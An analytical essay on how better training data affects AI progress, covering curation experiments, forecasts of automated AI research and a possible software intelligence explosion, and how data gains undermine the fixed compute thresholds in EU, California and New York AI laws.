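DataComp-LM shows how little compute such tests can take. Its smallest standard run takes 26 hours on one H100 chip, while a run with 6.9 billion parameters takes 3,700 hours, so about 140 small tests use as much compute as one larger one. Across ten ways of curating text, scores in the small runs had a correlation of 0.885 with scores in the larger ones. But the best filter in a small test may be too strict for a larger run, since the Apple team found that the best filter becomes less strict as compute grows.

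Progress in curation could therefore speed up if AI systems take over this research, but faster searching doesn't increase the gains left to find. If only the hypothetical 4x from better selection remained, researchers working ten times as fast would exhaust it in about four months instead of 3.4 years. Automation would help more in the long run if it also made new tasks and environments cheaper to build, as Kokotajlo expects.

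### What evidence on generalization would settle

The disagreement between Millidge and Kokotajlo depends largely on how much training for one skill helps with others. He et al. found some transfer between similar tasks, such as coding tasks from different software projects, but we can't infer from this whether training on software helps a model with, say, accounting.

If their exponent of 0.41 holds, each halving of the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.41), or about 5.4, times as many different environments. If the price of an environment stays the same, each halving costs far more than the one before, which supports Millidge's view. But if automation cuts the price fivefold between halvings, the cost hardly rises.

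A more direct test would leave whole occupations out of training. A developer could train several generations of models on environments from some jobs, then measure how much they improve at jobs that none of the environments cover. It could also count how many environments each generation needs to reach a fixed standard in a new job. If that number fell steeply, it would support Kokotajlo's view, because each new skill would take fewer environments to add than the last. If it stayed about the same, developers would have to build environments for nearly every skill separately, as Millidge fears. Outsiders can't run this test on the leading models, because they don't know which skills developers have already trained.

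## What does the role of data imply for forecasts of AI progress?

A forecast of AI progress depends on future data gains even if the forecaster never mentions data. Forecasters usually extrapolate effective compute, which is training compute times the compute multiplier, and most treat the multiplier as a single trend.

### Five years with and without data gains

As a made-up example, suppose software progress runs at 3x a year, with better data contributing 1.5x and better algorithms 2x. Over five years, that compounds to 3⁵ = 243x, but only to 2⁵ = 32x if data stopped improving at the start.

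The resulting delay depends on how fast training compute grows. It has grown 4x to 5x a year since 2010, according to figures cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. At 4x a year, effective compute grows 12x a year with data gains and 8x without them, so progress that would take five years with data gains takes six without them. If training compute stayed fixed, losing the data gains would stretch five years of progress to almost eight.

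The delay also grows with data's share. In the experiment that paired old and new recipes with old and new text, data accounted for 72% of the gain, averaged over counting the recipe first and counting the text first. If data supplied 72% of a 3x yearly gain, algorithms alone would supply 1.36x a year, or only 4.7x in five years.

Errors in estimating the rate of software progress have shifted past AI forecasts by a decade or more. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, describes several earlier forecasts in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated the compute needed for human-level AI by comparison with the human brain, and her median date was 2050. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI cites a critique that this may have been over a decade too late because she underestimated software progress. Tom Davidson's later model originally gave 2040, but with newer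 figures for compute and algorithms it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Research that speeds itself up

If AI systems take over AI research, better software could make them better researchers, able to produce still better software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* calls a runaway version of this loop on existing hardware a "software intelligence explosion", and counts better data among the software improvements.

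Whether the loop runs away depends on the returns to research effort, r. Ho defines r so that doubling all the research effort spent so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. If AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency doubles the research effort that the same chips provide, then each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before |
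|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x |
| 1 | The same |
| 2 | 0.71x |

If the value is above 1, progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it, and if it is below 1, progress slows down. Some published estimates are above 1 and others are below it. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models.

One way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, both on a log scale. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each grows 3x a year, which gives r = 1. Ho now thinks software efficiency grows nearer 10x a year, which would give ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, so he considers earlier estimates of r too low. But he isn't sure that progress was so fast before the recent rise of post-training, and research effort may also be growing faster than 3x a year. OpenAI reported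 in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running models to write code internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

Cunningham and colleagues drop the assumption that twice the efficiency gives twice the research effort. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and ask how much research effort rises with each point. Acceleration sustains itself if:

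r × (rise in research effort per point) × 6.5 > 1

A model gains 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. With r = 1, each point has to raise research effort by about 15% to reach the threshold. After Anthropic's models had gained 16 points, the company's engineers reported that AI made them 4x as productive. That is 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and according to the paper the 4x is very likely too high.

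But the threshold itself depends on the rate of software progress. Keeping the paper's other figures gives:

| Yearly software progress | r | Rise in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2x (algorithms alone in the earlier example) | 0.63 | 24% |
| 3x | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10x | 2.1 | 7% |

At 10x a year, 9% would be enough. If AI had really made the engineers only 2x as productive, the figure would be about 4% a point, which is too low in every row. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, describes the calibration as very loose and doesn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

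### Gains that need larger training runs

These estimates of r attribute all software progress to research effort. Ho objects that much of it may have come from larger training runs. The transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs is an example. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips could not get gains that way, a limit Ho calls a compute bottleneck, so r would be lower for them.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the size of the effect, using an earlier version of the results from Gundlach and colleagues. At the compute levels developers actually used, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Assuming research effort grew 3x a year, using the slower rate lowers r from about 1.1 to about 0.6, below the threshold.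 Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to transformers. These figures measure efficiency by loss, so they largely miss gains from better data.

Forethought adds that the same evidence can also support the opposite conclusion. If each new level of compute makes new kinds of improvement possible, past rates are a poor guide to what researchers would find at the next level. If an explosion began after developers had reached 10³² FLOP, there might be many algorithms left to discover that don't help at 10²⁷. Larger experiments also make good ideas easier to recognise. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might need 100 times less compute than an LSTM, which would be hard to overlook.

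Experiments need compute as well. Ho cites Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments. A fixed supply of chips would therefore limit how many ideas automated researchers could test.

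Ho suggests that data gains might avoid the training bottleneck, for example if developers could cause an explosion just by building better training environments. He notes that models improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms.

But data gains can also depend on scale. Strict filtering helps most in small training runs, so a fixed compute budget wouldn't limit it, but a fixed stock of text limits how much it can add. Reinforcement learning has roughly the opposite problem because, as Forethought points out, it works poorly on small models, which succeed too rarely to learn much. This needn't stop a company whose models are already large enough, so training environments seem the more likely way around the bottleneck. Ho still thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before.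 He gives about a 15% chance to something like a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year.

### What would limit the supply of data?

If data is the main driver of AI progress, the pace of progress depends on how fast people or models can produce more of it. Forethought argues that a software explosion doesn't need a growing quantity of data, because software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data. But a software explosion does need better data, which today comes partly from experts' demonstrations and from environments in which a model has to reproduce software that people have built.

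Mechanize's *Sweatshop data is over* says that experts' tacit knowledge, skills and experience are now the bottleneck. Mechanize sells training environments, so it has an interest in this view. Redwood Research expects models to help substantially with building environments, and thinks a loop in which models produce their own training tasks could accelerate progress. But it judged that models would struggle to build high-quality environments mostly on their own, and saw no strong reason to expect this to change very soon.

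A better learning method could reduce the need for data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that Davidson expects AI to find one quickly, since humans already learn from little data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than Waymo's cars needed. Davidson also thinks AI can learn most of what it needs from digital environments. The article's example of learning without human data is AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours. Chess suits this approach unusually well because the rules decide who has won, whereas the quality of work in most jobs is harder to judge.

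Feedback from users may be the hardest input to speed up. It arrives only as fast as people use the models, and the result of a three-month project can't be seen for three months. Cunningham and colleagues include a slower loop, in which more capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more data, which makes the models more capable. They can't say how strong the loop is, because developers publish almost nothing about what they spend on data. They think that suppliers could expand post-training data more easily than developers could keep improving their filters for pretraining text, and that AI could automate some of the work.

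### Progress confined to the training tasks

Developers can build automatic checks for code and mathematics much more easily than for management or nursing. If models improve mainly at tasks like those in their training data, they may become excellent AI researchers without improving as much at other jobs.

Cunningham and colleagues call the skills useful for improving algorithms "narrow" and those that matter to the wider economy "broad". The research loop needs only the narrow skills, so it could accelerate even if economic growth did not, especially if a shortage of data held back the broad skills. A forecast based on coding tests might then be about right for coding but years too early for most other work. The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts largely on coding and research skills, and describes its translation from those skills to general ability as very rough.

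Progress on narrow tasks could also spread to others. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to optimise benchmarks might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with tasks where data is scarce.

### How forecasting models treat data

The AI Futures Project's model has no separate term for data. Eli Lifland, one of its developers, says that it "implicitly assumes" data progress is proportional to algorithmic progress. This assumption matters little while both continue at their usual rates, but it matters a great deal once automated research speeds up progress. As a hypothetical example, data might contribute 1.5x a year and algorithms 2x, and automation might compress four years of progress into one.

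| What speeds up fourfold | Software progress in that year |
|---|---|
| Both | 81x |
| Algorithms only | 24x |
| Data only | 10x |

In December 2025, the model gave Lifland a median of late 2030 for an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff. He adjusted this by hand to mid-2032, mainly because of possible mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. He says data could be more or less of a bottleneck than it is in the model, but guesses that including it would lengthen his forecast a bit. An August 2026 update by AI Futures Project keeps the assumption of proportional progress but adds the training time needed to put software improvements into use, which makes very rapid acceleration less likely.

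Several other models combine all software progress into one figure. Davidson's model and GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, multiply software efficiency by training compute. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) extrapolates compute growth and algorithmic progress with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model.

In their diagrams, Cunningham and colleagues show data as an input to capability, separate from training compute and algorithms, that can become a bottleneck. But their numerical estimate leaves data out, and they list research and development on data as a topic for future work.

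The LessWrong essay *Data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* treats data as a separate bottleneck in a simulation. It criticises *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by AI Futures Project, for overlooking how little training data exists for projects that last months. It suggests that this shortage could delay AI by years or even decades. No delay on that scale is visible yet. AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in August 2026 and found that progress was running at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. But a shortage of data for very long projects might not show until models attempt them.

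### How soon others could match a capability

Forecasts of when AI will first reach a capability differ from forecasts of when many developers will have it. Data affects the second kind in particular, because later developers can copy some of the data.

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and a smaller developer can afford only 10²⁴. If software progress reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, it will close the hundredfold gap in 4.2 years. If the developer can also copy data that immediately reduces the compute needed by a factor of 5, only a factor of 20 remains, which takes 2.7 years.

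The smaller developer's wait is longer if algorithmic gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that these gains have helped developers with large amounts of compute more than those with less. If software progress at the smaller developer's scale were only 2x a year, the wait would be 6.6 years without the copied data and 4.3 years with it. Strict filtering of text, by contrast, helps developers with less compute more.

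Private training environments and exclusive contracts with suppliers limit how much data followers can copy. A leading developer gains less from paying experts to create data when that data is easier to copy. Fast copying could therefore help followers catch up while slowing progress at the frontier.

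## What does it imply for laws that use compute thresholds?

The European Union, California and New York use training compute to decide which AI models face their strictest safety rules. Each law sets a fixed threshold, measured in operations, but software progress keeps lowering the number of operations a developer needs to reach a given capability. Better data is a particular problem for these laws because it can make a model more capable without adding to the compute its developer has to report.

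### What the laws say

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and classes such a model as posing systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard against theft. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the Commission can also evaluate models before release and restrict access to them.

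A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Under Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, it must consider criteria that include the number of parameters, the compute, and "the quality or size of the data set, for example measured through tokens". The criteria therefore cover data quality, although counting tokens measures only size.

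California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who trains a model above that threshold must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amendments agreed after the legislature passed the act brought it close to California's law. It has the same compute and revenue thresholds but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

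The EU's law requires the Commission to amend its threshold when changes in technology make that necessary, for example because algorithms have improved. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. Unlike the EU's law, SB 53 has no procedure for treating a particular model below the threshold as if it were above it.

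### How far a fixed threshold drifts

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today. The table shows how much compute it would need after three years at several rates of software progress. The last column shows how long it would be before the requirement fell below 10²³ FLOP, the level above which the Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose.

| Yearly saving | Compute needed after three years | Time to fall below 10²³ FLOP |
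|---|---|---|
| 1.51x (better data alone) | 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 11 years |
| 1.57x (data and model recipe) | 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10 years |
| 3x (past models, by perplexity) | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 4.2 years |
| 10x (Anson Ho's best guess) | 10²² FLOP | 2 years |

For a threshold of 10²⁶, every figure in the middle column is ten times higher.

These rates are only illustrative, because the first two come from training runs no larger than a millionth of the EU threshold and the other two are very uncertain. But if the law is meant to catch a fixed level of capability, even the slowest rate in the table leaves the threshold more than three times too high after three years.

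### Should the threshold go down or up?

In Europe, most of the pressure is to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the regulatory news service MLex that France and Germany wanted it higher to ease the burden on local companies. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) reports that independent experts who had helped draft the EU's code of practice also urged an increase. The Commission was then planning an update. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 it had still not committed to one, although he expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The legal text of July 2026, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

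The calls for an increase make sense if the law should cover only the most advanced models of the day, because the threshold then has to rise as developers use more compute. At 4x a year, 10²⁵ would become 6.4 × 10²⁶ after three years. The drift calculation applies if the law should cover every model able to do some particular dangerous thing. The threshold then has to fall, and at 3x a year it would drop to 3.7 × 10²³ over the same period. The two thresholds would by then differ by a factor of more than 1,700.

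The EU's legal definition favours the first purpose, because it describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that this isn't a fixed level. On that reading, better data that everyone can use is no reason to lower the threshold, because the leading models improve too. Better data is a problem for the threshold when only some developers have it. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in efficiency between models. With a gap that large, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶, but only the second would exceed the EU threshold.

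But some dangers don't depend on what the best model can do. Ho's essay for Epoch AI raises the possibility that, soon after leading models become good enough to help novices make biological weapons, novices will have enough compute to train such models themselves. That depends on the rate of software progress. A threshold that rises with the frontier would offer no protection against this danger.

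Lowering the threshold also has a drawback, because it would cover some small models that took a lot of compute to train. The Commission's guidelines list a 1-billion-parameter language model that took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above a threshold of 3.7 × 10²³. Such a heavily overtrained model is not especially capable. Regulators would have to examine many harmless models to find a few worrying ones.

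### Why a compute count misses better data

The guidelines let developers estimate training compute as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so using better data of the same size doesn't change the estimate. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. A dataset that halves the compute needed for a capability makes a bigger difference than that margin of error, but the estimate doesn't include this improvement.

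Finding the better pages takes compute, but the guidelines exclude compute that improves a model only through what people learn from it, and give exploratory research as an example. This exclusion seems to cover most of the trial runs that developers use to compare filters.

Developers can also choose data to improve one skill, as the Apple team did when it selected web pages for a single benchmark. Someone could do the same for a dangerous skill, and the resulting model might need little compute and score poorly on general tests.

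A model that was good only at, say, designing toxins might even fall outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models altogether. In one of the guidelines' examples, a model takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech, so the Commission does not consider it general-purpose. California's law also covers only models built for general use. This gap would exist without any progress in data, but better methods of selecting and generating data make dangerous narrow models cheaper to build.

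### Whose compute counts?

When a model learns from text that another model wrote, some of the compute behind it is used outside its own training run, and the EU guidelines count part of that compute. If the synthetic text is not publicly accessible, the developer must add the compute used to generate it, including the compute for any text the developer later discarded. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. If the text is publicly accessible, none of that compute counts, because the Commission thinks such text may be impossible to tell apart from other public material.

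Counting the compute used to generate training data can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 40 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a 100-billion-parameter model wrote half of those tokens, reading one token for each token it wrote, generating them took about another 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, bringing the total to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| What the developer does with the synthetic text | Compute that counts | Above 10²⁵? |
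|---|---|---|
| Keeps it private and uses all of it | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |
| Keeps it private, having generated twice as much and discarded half | 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |
| Publishes all of it | 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No |

The three models could be equally capable. As written, the rule lets a developer get below the threshold by publishing its synthetic data, though the Commission could still designate the model. Publishing also gives the data to competitors, so few developers are likely to do it just to avoid the threshold.

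When a model is distilled from a teacher model, the guidelines don't count the compute used to train the teacher. Meta used a much larger Llama 3 model to improve Llama 3 8B, and training that larger model took far more compute than the EU threshold, but none of that compute counts toward the 8B model's total. If it did, every small model with a large teacher would exceed the threshold, however weak the small model was. The guidelines do count the compute used to generate private training text with the teacher.

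A different rule applies when another company fine-tunes a model. The Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that means fine-tuning it on more than 5 trillion. Yet transferring much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to smaller models took less than a thousandth as many tokens. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the criterion. It calls the one-third figure indicative, and in principle the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk.

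California's definition counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change that the developer makes. It doesn't mention compute used to generate synthetic data or train a teacher model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. This approach accounts for capabilities passed from teacher to student without requiring anyone to add up FLOP, but a regulator has to know which model was the teacher. Developers often don't disclose that, and a company that copied a rival's model in violation of its terms of service has good reason to hide it.

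### A poor measure or a useful first filter?

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models regularly outperform larger ones, and better data, fine-tuning and distillation all improve models in ways that a count of training operations largely doesn't reflect. She concludes that fixed thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. If governments use thresholds anyway, she recommends adjusting them as the field changes and combining compute with other measures of risk.

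In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend using thresholds only as a first filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look. Capability tests and other evidence would then determine what precautions a developer has to take. They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but a developer can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can partly verify it. A threshold also exempts the great majority of developers, who could never afford a training run large enough to reach it.

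Mertens and colleagues' results support part of each position. Compute explains most of the performance of the best models, so a high threshold should usually catch them. But the compute needed to match an older, modest score falls quickly, so a fixed threshold should miss more and more models that reach that score.

A compute threshold used as a first filter can catch a weak model or miss a capable one. Only the first mistake is easy to correct, because the developer has good reason to object and EU law lets it do so. When the threshold misses a capable model, nobody has to submit evidence about that model's risks, and the Commission has to notice the model on its own or through its scientific panel. Better data causes thresholds to miss capable models, so the defence of thresholds as a first filter depends heavily on how actively regulators look below them.

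### Other possible triggers

Hooker suggests a threshold that moves automatically, based on how a model's compute ranks against that of other recent models. Legislators wouldn't have to revise the number, but a developer couldn't be sure before training whether its model would be covered, because that would depend on what competitors did. A ranking based on compute would also still ignore data.

A law could instead address the problem directly by counting effective compute, which is a model's FLOP multiplied by the gain from its data and methods. But the gain depends on which baseline regulators compare the data with. The Apple team's selected pages gave a gain of 4.7x over one baseline and 1.8x over another. A run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on those pages would count as 2.4 × 10²⁵ with the first baseline and 9 × 10²⁴ with the second, so a law with a threshold of 10²⁵ would apply only if regulators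 used the first.

Testing capabilities avoids the need to convert data improvements into compute. EU law already allows the Commission to add benchmarks to its criteria, and Recital 111, in the law's preamble, says that thresholds and benchmarks should be strong predictors of capability and risk. A test can catch a small model trained on excellent data if it covers the right skill. But it can give a firm result only after much of the training is complete, which makes it less useful for deciding who must take precautions during training. Somebody also has to test many more models, and tests go out of date quickly. Developers now tune their data to raise benchmark scores, but if a high score brought legal duties, some would have a reason to keep it low.

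Another approach is to regulate the developer rather than the model, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute. They suggest a trigger such as a company's yearly spending on AI research and development. The rules would then cover everything a large company does, including its data work and small distilled models. The California and New York laws adopt this approach only in part. They have a revenue test, but it applies on top of the compute threshold, so a developer of any size whose models all stay below 10²⁶ operations is outside both laws.

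The main weakness of a trigger based on the developer is that it misses small companies, which gain most from cheap, copied data. A company that distils a leading model and specialises it with a few billion well-chosen tokens may have little revenue and a small research budget. A law could add a capability test for such companies, but regulators would still have to find them and pay for the testing.
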